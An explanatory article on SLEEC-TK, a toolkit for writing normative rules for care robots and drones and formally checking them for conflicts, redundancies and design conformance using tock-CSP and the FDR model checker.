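# SLEEC-TK: the toolkit of Ana Cavalcanti and colleagues for checking normative rules for autonomous agents

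## SLEEC rules and the language they are written in

SLEEC-TK is a free software toolkit from the University of York for writing down the norms that a robot or other autonomous agent must respect and checking them automatically. SLEEC stands for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural. Typical agents are a care robot that helps a person with a physical impairment dress at home and a drone that looks for fires. Ana Cavalcanti, a computer scientist at York, is part of the group that built the toolkit and developed its theory.

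UNESCO, the OECD and several standards bodies have published principles for how such agents should behave, such as privacy, dignity and autonomy, but an engineer cannot program a robot from a list of principles. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, point out that turning UNESCO's principle of "human oversight and determination" into requirements for a dressing robot takes substantial work, and that the work is different for a self-driving car. Even within one application, a principle can cover many behaviours. For a care robot, according to Townsend, Paterson and colleagues (2022), in *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules*, dignity may mean addressing the user as Doctor or Rabbi, keeping personal information confidential, letting people make their own tea, or helping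 them into religious vestments.

Lawyers, ethicists, psychologists and engineers each know part of what a set of rules should contain, and if they write separately they may contradict each other without noticing. *Specification and Validation of Normative Rules for Autonomous Agents* (Getir Yaman, Burholt and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a dressing robot that must open the curtains within three seconds of a request, but must not open them while the user is undressed. Both rules are sensible, but the robot cannot obey both if the user asks while undressed. A reader can easily miss such a conflict among dozens of rules with deadlines and exceptions, which explains the interest in a formal language with a tool that checks the rules.

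### From a principle to a rule

Townsend and colleagues describe a five-stage process for turning principles into rules. Users, carers, lawyers, ethicists and developers carry out every stage through discussion. They first collect the principles that matter in the robot's setting from law, professional codes, custom and moral philosophy (starting with the philosopher W. D. Ross's list of seven basic duties, which have no fixed ranking). For each principle, they find a proxy, something concrete that can stand for it, and match the proxy to something the robot can do, which gives them a preliminary rule. They then ask which other norms the rule could conflict with, add exceptions, and repeat until nobody raises a new concern.

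Choosing a proxy is the main step in making a principle programmable. A robot cannot detect autonomy, but it can ask a question and recognise the answer, so the user's assent can stand for the user's autonomy. Calinescu and colleagues apply this to ALMI, a prototype home robot for people with mild cognitive and physical impairments. The proxy is assent to a call for help, and the capability is voice recognition, which supplies a yes-or-no value named `humanAssents`. The resulting rule obliges the robot to call emergency support within four minutes of finding a person on the floor, unless the person does not assent, in which case the robot must refrain from calling for four minutes. The designers added `humanAssents` only after looking at the normative frameworks. Rules and capabilities therefore shape each other, since a robot can follow a rule about assent only if it can recognise assent.

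Townsend and colleagues concede that a set of rules about privacy may not capture everything that respect for privacy involves. When two principles conflict, they leave it to the stakeholders to judge which matters more in that setting and to record that judgement in an exception. They call the work a proof of concept and illustrate it with a single robot. The example shows that a principle can be turned into a usable rule, but not whether two groups of stakeholders following the same process would write the same rules.

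### Events, measures and rules

A specification in the SLEEC language has two blocks. The definitions block lists what the agent can perceive and do. *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements* (Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with a firefighting drone. An event happens at an instant and may come from a person (`CameraStart`, when an operator turns on the camera), a component (`BatteryCritical`) or the agent itself (`GoHome`). A measure is a value that the agent can read at any time: `personNearby` is true or false, `temperature` is a number, and `windSpeed` takes one of the ordered values light, moderate and strong. A constant is a fixed parameter, such as `ALARM_DEADLINE`, whose value the specification can leave open until deployment.

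Rules can require or forbid only events, and they use measures as conditions. A measure returns a definite value immediately, even when the agent has to infer it. For example, a robot may estimate a user's distress from heart rate, facial expression and tone of voice. The estimate may be poor, but the language cannot express uncertainty about it. Getir Yaman and colleagues plan to add probabilities so that it can.

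The rules block contains rules of the form "when trigger then response". The trigger is an event, with or without a condition on measures. For the drone, `when CameraStart and personNearby then SoundAlarm` requires it to warn a bystander that recording has begun. Adding `within 2 seconds` sets a deadline, because a late warning may come after the camera has invaded the bystander's privacy. If the loudspeaker might be broken, the rule's author can add `otherwise GoHome`, which requires the drone to fly back to base if the alarm has not sounded within the two seconds.

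A response may also forbid an event. The rule `when SoundAlarm then not GoHome within 5 minutes` stops a drone from returning to its base, where the operators may be standing, for five minutes after it sounds its alarm. Here "within" sets how long the ban lasts, whereas for a required event it sets the deadline.

Exceptions are written as clauses beginning with "unless", called defeaters. A defeater gives a condition on measures under which the response lapses or is replaced by a different one. This condition is checked when the trigger occurs, whereas "otherwise" takes effect when time runs out. The idea comes from defeasible reasoning, the branch of logic in which a conclusion holds by default but can be withdrawn in light of further information. Many legal and ethical norms also hold by default and allow exceptions. The lawyers, ethicists, sociologists and psychologists who helped design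 the syntax strongly preferred "unless" to the programmer's if-then-else, mainly because it stays readable when a rule has several exceptions. However, the order of the clauses matters more than a casual reader might expect.

### The curtain rule

One example is the dressing robot's rule about curtains, which Townsend and colleagues first developed in plain English. To respect the user's autonomy, the robot opens the curtains when told to. But open curtains may expose a user who is undressed, so an exception has the robot keep them closed and explain why. This protects privacy but limits autonomy, and a refusal could badly upset some users. A further exception therefore lets a highly distressed user have the curtains open even when undressed.

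Getir Yaman and colleagues formalise the basic rule as `when CurtainOpenRqt then CurtainsOpened within 60 seconds`. They then add an exception for an underdressed user, `unless userUnderDressed then RefuseRequest within 30 seconds`. The last clause covers distress, with the condition `userDistressed > medium` and the response `CurtainsOpened within 60 seconds`.

The last "unless" clause whose condition is true determines what the robot must do. If none of the conditions is true, the original response applies. In the curtain example, the robot must open the curtains if the user's distress is above medium. Otherwise, it must refuse if the user is underdressed and open them if not.

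| `userUnderDressed` | `userDistressed` | What decides | What the robot must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| false | medium | original response | open the curtains within 60 seconds |
| true | medium | undress clause | refuse within 30 seconds |
| true | high | distress clause | open the curtains within 60 seconds |

In the bottom row both conditions are true, and the distress clause overrides the other because it comes last. If the two clauses were swapped, the robot would refuse the same user. Relief from distress therefore takes priority over privacy only because of the order of the clauses. The robot reads both measures when the user makes the request, so a user who pulls on a gown ten seconds later is still refused and has to ask again.

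The distress clause repeats the original response in full because a defeater with no response of its own would cancel the rule, not restore the original response. Another rule for the same robot suggests that this is easy to overlook. The robot must call support within a minute of a fall, unless the user does not assent, unless there is an emergency. Getir Yaman and colleagues explain the rule as one that needs the user's assent only outside emergencies, which implies that in an emergency the robot should call regardless. But the emergency clause has no response attached, so by their own definition the rule requires nothing in an emergency, and a robot that left the user on the floor would not breach it. Repeating the duty to call support after "unless emergency" would fix the rule.

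### What the language leaves out

When experts in ethics, law, psychology and engineering wrote rules for the drone and the dressing robot, they found the language intuitive but had to change some of their rules to fit it.

Every "not" in a SLEEC rule needs a time limit, because a ban without one would disable the capability permanently. This makes sense for a machine that has to keep working, but it doesn't suit some norms. "Do not record a person who has refused" has no natural expiry date, so whoever writes the rule has to choose a number of minutes that has no basis in law or ethics. The restriction can also confuse readers of older papers. In the 2023 paper by Getir Yaman and colleagues, the rule against opening the curtains on an undressed user has no time limit, and the 2025 definition of the language gives a rule of that form no meaning.

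The experts also could not join two events in one response, so some of their rules contain events with names like `InformUserandReferToHumanCarer`, which combine two actions under one label. The tools match events by name, so if another rule forbade referral to a carer under its own label, no check would connect the two rules. In the plain-English curtain rule, the robot refuses and gives its reason, but the formal version has only `RefuseRequest`.

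The rules also can't use vague times. "In a few minutes" has to be replaced with a number, which is arguably a benefit, since an engineer would otherwise have to guess the time.

### Processes, traces and the model checker

A computer can compare rules only if each has an exact mathematical meaning, so the toolkit translates them into tock-CSP. CSP (Communicating Sequential Processes) is a notation for systems that interact, introduced by the computer scientist Tony Hoare in 1978. A process in CSP is a pattern of permitted behaviour, and a trace is one sequence of events that the process allows. Tock-CSP adds an event, tock, to mark the passing of one unit of time, which is one second in the toolkit. For the curtain rule, one trace is a request, a reading that the user is underdressed, a reading of medium distress, two tocks and then a refusal. The same sequence with the curtains opening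 at the end is not a trace, nor is one in which 31 tocks pass before the refusal. FDR is a model checker for CSP, a program that searches all the states a process can reach to test whether a property holds. If the property fails, FDR can return a counterexample, which is a trace that leads to the failure.

### How the toolkit came about

The first version of the tool, SLEECVAL, appeared in 2023 and could check rules against one another but not against the design of a robot. The underlying theory was released as a preprint the same year, in *Specification, Validation and Verification of Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Requirements* (Yaman, Cavalcanti and Calinescu, 2023). SLEEC-TK followed in 2024 and added the check on designs. *Toolkit for specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic* (Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) describes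 it as a set of plugins for Eclipse, a widely used programming environment, with open-source code and a standalone version for people who only want to check rules. The full theory was published in a journal in 2025. *The SLEEC Framework for Normative Requirements Engineering* (Ribeiro, Calinescu and Cavalcanti, 2026), a tutorial written for the formal methods conference FM 2026, held in Japan in May of that year, applies the whole method to the dressing robot. Other groups have also begun to use the rules. De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026) enforce them while a system is running, in *A Process to Enforce Ethical Requirements of Autonomous Systems at Runtime*.

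Sinem Getir Yaman is the first author of the 2023, 2024 and 2025 papers on the tool and its theory. According to the authors' contribution statements, Cavalcanti contributed funding, supervision and review to the process that derives rules from principles, while others conceived it. For SLEEC-TK, she contributed to the concept, the method and the formal analysis, while Getir Yaman, Pedro Ribeiro, Charlie Burholt and Maddie Jones wrote the software. She had a larger part in the 2025 theory paper, including work on the original draft and some of the software.

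Cavalcanti's influence seems strongest on the formal side, where the toolkit draws directly on her earlier research. In 2019, she, Alvaro Miyazawa and others presented RoboChart, a diagram language for robot control software. Engineers use it to draw the designs that SLEEC-TK checks. In 2022, she published the account of tock-CSP that the checks rely on, with James Baxter and Ribeiro.

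## How the toolkit finds conflicting and redundant rules

SLEEC-TK translates each rule into its own tock-CSP process, then compares the processes in pairs. What counts as a conflict or a redundancy depends on the details of this translation, some of which would surprise a reader who knows the rules only in English.

### How a rule becomes a process

The process for a rule alternates between two phases. It waits for the trigger, and while it waits it restricts nothing. When the trigger occurs and its conditions hold, the process enforces the response, and then it goes back to waiting. One of the drone's rules requires it to sound its alarm within two seconds if the camera starts while a person is nearby. In simplified form, Getir Yaman and colleagues translate it in their 2025 paper as follows:

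```
Rule      = Waiting ; Enforcing ; Rule
Waiting   = (CameraStart → Reading) □ (SoundAlarm → Waiting)
Reading   = 0 ◀ (personNearby?v → if v then Skip else Waiting)
Enforcing = 2 ◀ (SoundAlarm → Skip)
```

The arrow means "and then", the box offers a choice of events, and `Skip` ends a phase. The symbol ◀ sets a deadline. The number on its left is how many tocks may pass before the process on its right does something visible. With a deadline of 0, the process reads `personNearby` before any time passes. If nobody is nearby, it returns to waiting. The branch `SoundAlarm → Waiting` lets the drone sound its alarm for unrelated reasons while the rule does not apply.

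The enforcing phase takes one of four basic forms, depending on the response:

| Response in the rule | Process | What the process allows |
|---|---|---|
| `SoundAlarm` | `SoundAlarm → Skip` | the alarm, after any amount of time |
| `SoundAlarm within 2 seconds` | `2 ◀ (SoundAlarm → Skip)` | the alarm, after at most two tocks |
| `SoundAlarm within 2 seconds otherwise GoHome` | `(SoundAlarm → Skip) ▵₂ (GoHome → Skip)` | the alarm for two seconds, then going home instead |
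| `not GoHome within 5 minutes` | `Wait(300)` | 300 tocks and nothing else |

If the rule has defeaters, the process first reads all their measures at once to select a response. A clause without a response becomes `Skip`.

The top row of the table shows that a response without a deadline can be postponed forever. A drone that films a bystander and never sounds its alarm does not break the rule, because the alarm could always come later. Similarly, under the fallback in the third row, a drone with a broken loudspeaker must go home but may hover indefinitely first, unless the rule's author gives `GoHome` a deadline too.

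While a process is enforcing a response, it blocks every other event that its rule mentions. `Wait(300)` allows only tocks, so the rule against going home after an alarm also unintentionally forbids a second alarm during those five minutes. Likewise, the curtain rule has no trace in which the user asks twice before the robot responds, although a robot can't stop a user from repeating a request.

Once the robot has responded, the rule doesn't restrict it until the next trigger. A robot that refuses to open the curtains for an undressed user may open them a second later without breaking the rule. To keep them closed, the stakeholders would have to add a separate ban with its own time limit.

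### Running two rules together

Two rules can interfere with each other only if they share an event. The 2023 version, SLEECVAL, also compared rules that shared only a measure, and Getir Yaman and colleagues still describe the checks this way in their 2024 paper on SLEEC-TK. The 2025 theory excludes these pairs because two rules can both use the temperature without restricting each other. A set of 21 rules has 210 pairs, and the toolkit skips those with no event in common.

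For each remaining pair, the toolkit runs the two processes in parallel and synchronises them on the events they share. A shared event can then happen only when both rules allow it, and time can advance by a second only when both rules allow that. An event that appears in only one of the rules can happen whenever that rule allows it.

The check must also use the same measured values for both rules. If one rule read the temperature as 20 degrees and the other as 40, the check could report a conflict that no real situation would produce. The toolkit therefore adds an environment process, which accepts any value the first time a rule reads a measure and gives the same value at every later reading. The York group's *SLEEC tutorial* shows a counterexample in which `userUnderDressed.true` appears twice in a row, once for each rule.

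Because the environment process never changes a value, the check leaves out situations in which values change. Suppose one rule sends the drone home within a minute of a critical battery if the temperature is below 25 degrees, and another keeps it in place for five minutes after it confirms a fire if the temperature is above 35. The battery could become critical at 20 degrees, and the fire could heat the air to 40 half a minute later. The two rules would then conflict, but the check would miss this because it holds the temperature at 20 throughout.

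FDR also needs a finite range for each numeric measure. SLEEC-TK sets a default range, which users can change. For example, if the range stopped at 35 degrees, the check would never reach a clause that applies above that temperature.

### What counts as a conflict

Getir Yaman and colleagues define the absence of conflict in terms of traces. Let P be the combined process for the two rules and the environment, and let "P after t₁" be what remains of P once the trace t₁ has happened. The rules are conflict free if and only if:

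> for every trace t₁ of P, there is a trace t₂ of (P after t₁) that contains an event other than tock.

Whatever has happened so far, some event other than the passing of time must still be possible, now or later. A temporary ban alone passes this test because it ends, but a permanent ban on the only permitted event would fail it.

A pair of rules can fail through a deadlock, where nothing more can happen, not even a tock, or through a timed deadlock, where time can pass but no other event will ever be possible. The toolkit writes an FDR assertion for each. According to the *SLEEC tutorial*, the first is a standard deadlock check and the second checks for divergence, the CSP term for a process that runs forever without any visible event.

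#### A deadlock: the battery and the alarm

One of the drone's rules is `when BatteryCritical and temperature < 25 then GoHome within 1 minutes`. The low temperature suggests that there is no fire nearby, so the drone should save itself for later work. Another is `when SoundAlarm then not GoHome within 5 minutes`. FDR finds a deadlock and returns this counterexample:

| Second | What happens | Go-home rule | Alarm rule |
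|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | the battery becomes critical at 20 degrees | `GoHome` due by second 60 | no restriction yet |
| 13 | the drone sounds its alarm | 47 seconds left | `GoHome` banned until second 313 |
| 60 | nothing can happen | `GoHome` due before another tock | ban lasts another 253 seconds |

At second 60, the go-home rule blocks the next tock because its deadline has arrived, and the alarm rule blocks `GoHome`. The curtain conflict in the 2023 paper by Getir Yaman and colleagues is of the same kind. After three tocks, the robot can neither open the curtains nor let more time pass.

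This kind of conflict requires a deadline. If the go-home rule had none, the drone could wait until second 313 and then leave, and the two rules would pass the check. Leaving out deadlines therefore weakens the rules and removes some of their conflicts from the results. Adding the fallback `otherwise LandNearby` to the go-home rule is a more useful way to remove the conflict, because it would give the drone a permitted action at second 60.

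#### A timed deadlock: going home or sounding the alarm

The 2025 paper illustrates timed deadlock with another pair of drone rules. When the battery becomes critical, both normally require the drone to start its camera. If a person is nearby, the first rule instead requires it to go home, and the second requires it to sound the alarm. Above 35 degrees, the first requires it to sound the alarm, and the second requires it to go home. None of the responses has a deadline.

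In FDR's counterexample, the battery becomes critical with a person nearby and a temperature of 33 degrees. One rule then requires `GoHome` and the other requires `SoundAlarm`. Both rules mention both events, so each blocks the event that the other requires. Time can pass forever, but neither event can happen.

In English this is hardly a contradiction, since a drone could fly home and sound its alarm on the way. The conflict arises because the translation treats the events listed in a rule's clauses as alternatives that exclude one another until the required one has happened. If the drone goes home first, it breaks the rule that requires the alarm, and if it sounds the alarm first, it breaks the other. If the stakeholders had written only `when BatteryCritical then GoHome` and `when BatteryCritical then SoundAlarm`, neither rule would include the other's response and the pair would pass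 the check.

The exclusive reading makes sense for the curtain rule, because refusing a request and granting it are mutually exclusive. It may not be what the stakeholders meant for the drone.

### Whether an agent could avoid the conflict

By definition, two rules conflict if even one trace that they permit leads to a dead end, whether or not the agent could have taken another path. It does not follow that no implementation can satisfy a set of conflicting rules, as Getir Yaman and colleagues write, or that no implementation can always obey a conflicting pair together, as the later overview by Calinescu and colleagues says.

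The battery example shows the difference, though the paper does not discuss it. The alarm at second 13 is the drone's own action. If the drone flies home at second 5, before sounding any alarm, it obeys both rules. The toolkit has found a dead end that the drone can reach but can also avoid.

Going home early does not help if the alarm comes first. Suppose the drone sounds its alarm to warn a bystander and its battery becomes critical a minute later, at 20 degrees. It must then be home within a minute, but the ban on going home has four minutes left. To be sure of obeying both rules, the drone could sound its alarm only when its battery is certain to last at least four more minutes. Such a drone is possible, so the rules are not strictly incompatible. But it might have to stay silent when another rule requires a warning, so the stakeholders would probably do better to change one of the two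 rules.

Some conflicts leave the agent no such choice. The home robot ALMI must call emergency support within two minutes of a smoke alarm, but if a person falls and does not agree to a call, it must not call for four minutes. If the smoke alarm goes off one minute after such a fall, the robot has to call by the third minute and may not call until the fourth. Both triggers come from the robot's environment, so no design can prevent the conflict. Calinescu and colleagues say that it occurs if the smoke alarm sounds within three minutes of the fall. Under the rules as they print them, the window is only two minutes, because if the alarm sounds later, the ban ends before the call is due. Their proposed repair, a ban of one minute, works in either case.

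LEGOS-SLEEC, a related tool from Toronto, classifies conflicts differently. Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, call a conflict vacuous if triggering the rule always leads to a violation, and situational if it does so only after certain histories. All 20 conflicts they found in their case studies were situational. Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues (2025), in *LEGOS-SLEEC*, use the fall and the smoke alarm as their example of a situational conflict.

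By this definition, the drone's conflict is situational too. When the battery becomes critical, the drone can still obey both rules, until the alarm at second 13 makes a violation inevitable. The definition locates the mistake better than a trace that ends at second 60, but it puts the drone, which could have avoided the violation by not sounding the alarm, in the same class as the home robot, which had no way to avoid one.

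To separate the two cases, a tool would need information about which events the agent controls. The SLEEC language declares `BatteryCritical` and `SoundAlarm` both as events, without marking this difference. If it did, a tool could test for realisability, which means that the agent has some strategy that obeys every rule whatever the environment does. For now, a person has to read the counterexample and work out whether the agent or the environment caused each event. A check on ethical rules should probably report too many dead ends rather than too few, but stakeholders who believe that no implementation is possible may delete a rule when a constraint on the design would have been enough.

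### What counts as a redundancy

A rule is redundant if another rule already forbids everything that it forbids. For two conflict-free rules, Getir Yaman and colleagues express this by comparing traces. The rule r₂ is redundant with respect to r₁ if every trace of r₁ matches some trace of r₂, once the readings of measures and any events that r₁ does not mention have been removed. Put simply:

> traces(r₁) ⊆ traces(r₂)

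The stricter rule has fewer traces, so the redundant rule is the one with the larger set.

The 2023 paper by Getir Yaman and colleagues gives a simple example of redundancy, using two rules for a dressing robot. The first is `when DressingStarted then DressingFinished`, and the second adds `within 2 minutes`. Every trace that the second rule allows has at most 120 tocks between the start and the finish, and the first rule allows all of these traces. The first rule also allows a trace with 121 tocks, which the second forbids. The first rule is therefore redundant, and the stakeholders can delete it without changing what the robot may do.

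Since the direction matters, the toolkit tests each pair of rules both ways, using refinement checks in FDR. It builds on the mechanised version of tock-CSP from *Sound reasoning in tock-CSP* (Baxter, Ribeiro and Cavalcanti, 2021), which points out that the standard semantics of CSP is inadequate for reasoning about refinement between timed processes. The toolkit generates an assertion that a rule is *not* redundant, so a failed assertion reveals a redundancy. FDR then has no counterexample because the refinement holds, so the user learns which rule is weaker but gets no trace explaining why.

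SLEECVAL marks conflicts as errors and redundancies only as warnings. A redundant rule does not harm the robot's behaviour, and it may help stakeholders see what their other rules imply. If one rule in a pair mentions an event that the other does not, it is usually not redundant, but it can be if the response containing that event is unreachable, so the toolkit tests those pairs too. It does not detect a rule that is made redundant only by several other rules together.

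Taken literally, the published definition removes tocks from the traces along with the other events that r₁ does not mention, which would make the two dressing rules equivalent. Cavalcanti and colleagues clearly intend to keep the tocks, since they treat a rule without a deadline as weaker than the same rule with one.

The other problem is that the definition requires the two traces to agree only on the measures that r₁ uses. Suppose the two-minute limit applied only `when DressingStarted and userUnderDressed`, and r₁ were the dressing rule with no limit and no condition. Any slow trace of r₁ would then match a trace of the conditional rule in which the user is fully dressed and the limit does not apply. The conditional rule would count as redundant, although it alone sets a deadline when the user is underdressed. Requiring the comparison to hold for every value of the measures in both rules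 would fix this.

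## How a robot's design is checked against the rules

After stakeholders have removed the conflicts from their rules, engineers have to build a robot that follows them. Unlike SLEECVAL, SLEEC-TK has a component that checks the design of a robot's control software against each rule, so engineers can find violations before they write the code. The SLEEC experts supply the rules, and an engineer supplies the design as a RoboChart diagram.

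### Designs in RoboChart

A RoboChart diagram is a state machine. Its boxes are the states the software can be in, and its arrows show what moves the software between them. The notation builds on UML, a standard family of software diagrams, and adds clocks and deadlines. The physical robot appears only as a "robotic platform", which *Formally Verified Animation for RoboChart using Interaction Trees* (2023) describes as a set of variables, events and operations. For example, a single true-or-false value may represent a camera and its vision software.

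RoboTool, the editor for these diagrams, automatically translates them into tock-CSP, and FDR can then check the translation against the rules. Engineers use the same method for ordinary safety requirements. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) applies it to a nuclear inspection robot that must stay out of unsafe zones.

In SLEEC-TK, the engineer writes one assertion per rule, and the toolkit returns a table of passes and failures. In their 2024 paper, Getir Yaman and colleagues show such a table for a home-care robot tested against three rules. They also check that the design cannot deadlock, a sensible precaution because a deadlocked design never misses a deadline and could pass just because it has stopped.

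The 2025 paper by Getir Yaman and colleagues includes a small design for the firefighting drone. The drone first reads the wind speed and the temperature. If the wind is not strong and the temperature is above 35 degrees, which suggests a fire, it starts its camera and begins recording. It then checks every second whether a person is nearby and whether its battery is charged, and sounds its alarm if it finds someone. If the battery becomes critical and the last reading was low, the drone flies home.

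### What conformance means

In ordinary refinement, a design meets a specification if every trace of the design is also a trace of the specification. This is too strict for SLEEC rules because the process for a rule contains only the events and measures that the rule mentions. For example, the process for the rule that bans going home after an alarm has no trace in which a camera starts, so any drone with a camera would fail the check.

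Measures cause a second difficulty, because the process for a rule reads them in a fixed order. A dressing robot that uses a different order, checking the user's distress before checking whether the user is dressed, does nothing wrong. Calinescu and colleagues point out that an agent can keep track of its environment in many ways, and that the rules are not meant to restrict how it does so.

However, the values of the measures must still agree, even though their readings can come in a different order. Suppose the drone detects a person and stays silent. If FDR could match this trace with a trace of the rule in which `personNearby` is false, the rule would require no alarm and the drone would wrongly pass.

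Getir Yaman and colleagues combine these requirements in their definition of conformance. Let D be the process generated from the design, E(r) the events that rule r mentions and M(r) its measures. The notation t ↾ E(r) stands for the trace t with everything outside E(r) removed. The design conforms to the rule, written r ⊨TT D, if and only if:

> for every trace t₁ of (D ; Stop), there is a trace t₂ of r such that
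>
> (1) t₁ ↾ E(r) = t₂ ↾ E(r), and
>
> (2) at every event from E(r) in these traces, t₁ and t₂ record the same value for each measure in M(r).

`Stop` is a process that does nothing further. The process for a rule never terminates, so without `Stop`, a design that shut itself down would fail the check just because it shut down.

To run the check, the toolkit weakens the process for the rule so that it accepts extra events and readings in any order. FDR then tests ordinary refinement against the weakened process. CSP users normally write specifications that allow unrelated events from the start, but Getir Yaman and colleagues found that style awkward for detecting conflicts and redundancies.

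### The drone that leaves too early

FDR confirms that the drone sounds its alarm within two seconds of starting to film a bystander. But the design breaks `when SoundAlarm then not GoHome within 5 minutes`, and FDR returns this counterexample:

```
windSpeed.light, temperature.36, CameraStart, personNearby.true,
BatteryCharged.false, SoundAlarm, tock, BatteryCritical, GoHome
```

The drone detects a person and a low battery as soon as it starts recording, so it sounds its alarm. One second later the battery becomes critical and the drone flies home, although the ban lasts another 299 seconds.

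As with the definition of redundancy, the comparison has to keep the tocks, although clause (1) read literally removes them. Without the tocks, this drone and one that waits the full five minutes would have the same trace, `SoundAlarm, GoHome`.

The experts had narrowed this ban to `when SoundAlarm and batteryCharged` while resolving problems among the rules. Getir Yaman and colleagues report that the unchanged design passes the narrower rule. The trace above no longer breaks it, since the battery is already low when the alarm sounds. But their description of the design apparently allows the battery to read as charged when the alarm sounds and as low a second later, in which case the drone would break even the narrower rule. They do not explain why FDR finds no such trace.

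The design fails another of the experts' rules, for when the battery is critical. Normally the drone must go home, but if a person is nearby and the temperature is above a set maximum, it must sound its alarm instead. The drone does not check again for people before it leaves, so it goes home in both cases. Here the engineers have to change the design.

In the same design, if the battery becomes critical before recording begins, the software terminates and the drone never goes home. The rule allows this weakness because it sets no deadline for `GoHome`.

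### The call for help

The dressing robot's design has two state machines that run in parallel, one for dressing and one for monitoring the user. Both use the same routine to call support. If the user assents, the routine places a call, which must go through within 60 seconds. The design engineer added this deadline to meet an extra requirement for users who fall.

FDR finds that the design can break the rule about abandoned dressing:

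```
when DressingAbandoned then {RetryAgreed within 2 minutes
    otherwise {SupportCalled unless not assentToSupportCalls}}
```

The English rule gives the robot two minutes to agree on another attempt with the user and requires it to call support if that fails. An earlier call for some other reason seems compatible with the rule. The translated process, however, allows only `RetryAgreed` during those two minutes, so it forbids `SupportCalled` until they are over.

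In the counterexample, the user falls and assents to a call, and the robot starts to place it. The robot has also begun a dressing session, which is now abandoned. From that moment, the design and the rule make incompatible demands:

| Time after dressing is abandoned | The design | The retry rule |
|---|---|---|
| up to 60 seconds | the call must go through | no call unless the user agrees to a retry |
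| 60 to 120 seconds | too late for the call | still no call without a retry |
| after 120 seconds | too late for the call | support must be called if the user assents |

Getir Yaman and colleagues blame the extra deadline. The retry rule does not conflict with the rule that requires a call after a fall, so they think a design could obey both if it had more time. They concluded that the engineers should relax the deadline, and a domain expert agreed that one minute was too strict.

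Under the published definitions, this repair does not seem to be enough. A longer deadline allows a later call but does not prevent an early one, which would still break the retry rule. The paper also states the fall rule with a one-minute limit, so a design that took longer would break that rule instead.

The conflict check misses this because the ban ends if the user agrees to another attempt at dressing (`RetryAgreed`), and the robot may then call support. A person lying on the floor would have to agree to be dressed before the robot could get help. The robot cannot make the user agree, so a test of realisability would probably reject the two rules as printed.

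The stakeholders would do better to change the retry rule so that the call that follows a failed retry is a separate event. This would lift the ban on emergency calls, a ban they probably never intended. The check was still useful because it exposed a dangerous combination that comparing the rules had missed. But the counterexample does not show whether the fault is in the design, the rule or the translation, and in this case the expert's answer would make a fallen user wait longer.

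### How many rules the check covered

The toolkit can check a rule only if the robot's design includes every event the rule mentions. After the experts had resolved the conflicts and redundancies, only two of the drone's nine rules met this condition, and the design failed one of them. For the dressing robot, Getir Yaman and colleagues checked five of 16 rules, and its design also failed one.

They had encouraged the experts to imagine capabilities that the robots did not yet have, which explains why so many rules were left out. For a real product, leaving them out could be a mistake. A rule never applies if the design lacks the event that triggers it. But if the design has the trigger and lacks the required response, the robot will break the rule whenever the trigger occurs, and an engineer should probably treat this as a failure.

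FDR took 14 seconds to check the drone against its two rules and 863 seconds (about 14 minutes) to check the dressing robot against four of its five. The checks ran on a server with two AMD processors and two tebibytes of memory. These times are short enough for checks done before deployment, and engineers can check different rules in parallel. But both designs are small, and the time depends mainly on the size of the design. FDR is not optimised for timed models, so a full robot controller could have too many states for it. Getir Yaman and colleagues suggest automated theorem proving as an alternative for larger designs.

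### From the model to the robot

If a design passes the check, no trace of its model breaks the rule. This holds for the physical robot only as far as the model matches the robot's sensors and code.

FDR checks the drone's design with `personNearby` both true and false, but it treats each value as correct, so the check does not cover sensor errors. If the real camera misses a bystander behind smoke, the drone films that person without a warning, even though its software behaves exactly as the verified model does.

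Deadlines in a model can hide similar assumptions. The dressing robot's design requires a support call to go through within 60 seconds, so the model has no trace in which the call takes longer. On a real telephone network, it may. The engineers would need to test the network or add a fallback to the design.

Calinescu and colleagues address part of this problem with code generation. Once a RoboChart model has passed the checks, existing tools can translate it into code for simulation or deployment, so programmers do not have to reimplement the design by hand and risk departing from it. If the translator is correct, this narrows the gap between model and code, but it does not reduce camera errors or delays in the telephone network.

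Calinescu and colleagues acknowledge that linking an agent's abstract capabilities to its low-level actions remains difficult. Part of the difficulty is that a person's consent may need renewing only after days or weeks, whereas a robot processes its sensor data in fractions of a second. Engineers therefore have to decide how often to refresh each measure. Calinescu and colleagues suggest using detailed simulations of the robot and its surroundings, known as digital twins, but say that researchers still need to link these formally to the rules.

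Another option is to correct the model while the robot works. In *Symbolic Runtime Verification and Adaptive Decision-Making for Robot-Assisted Dressing*, Rafiq, Vazquez Flores and Calinescu (2025) use sensor data to update the probabilities in their model of dressing. This could help with uncertain conditions, which the SLEEC language cannot yet express.

### When an agent cannot pass

In the process that Calinescu and colleagues propose, when a check fails, the team first revises the design, the rules or the robot's capabilities. If no revision works, they cancel the project. This can happen because the stakeholders cannot agree, a necessary capability costs too much, or the robot is no longer useful without the features that caused the problem. Calinescu and colleagues call cancellation "a positive outcome" because it keeps an agent that could violate norms out of use and may reveal where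 regulation or technology falls short.

This policy is a reasonable default for a robot that works with vulnerable people, and it gives the check a purpose beyond documentation. But cancellation would also leave people who need help with dressing without the robot. The support-call example suggests that a team should first make sure the failure reflects a norm that somebody holds. The toolkit can't enforce the policy, so a developer or regulator would have to adopt it.

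### Enforcement while the robot runs

De Sanctis and colleagues, a separate group based mainly in Italy, argue that earlier SLEEC tools, including SLEEC-TK, stop at verification and do not enforce the rules while the robot is running. Their system, SLEEC@run.time, adds a program called an enforcer, which monitors the robot's sensor data and determines which obligations apply. The enforcer sends these obligations to the robot as tasks that override its existing plan.

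In *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026) tried this with nine rules for a humanoid robot that helps diabetes patients in a rehabilitation centre. For example, if a patient asks for food outside mealtimes, the robot must explain why the patient has to wait. If the patient's glucose is low, the robot must instead offer an approved snack and tell the nurse. In simulation and on a real robot, the enforcer kept the robot within the rules and added negligible running time.

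Casadei, De Sanctis and colleagues propose building the rules into the robot's program with context-oriented programming, a style in which behaviour changes with context (*Leveraging Context-Oriented Programming to Implement Normative Rules in Autonomous Systems*, 2026).

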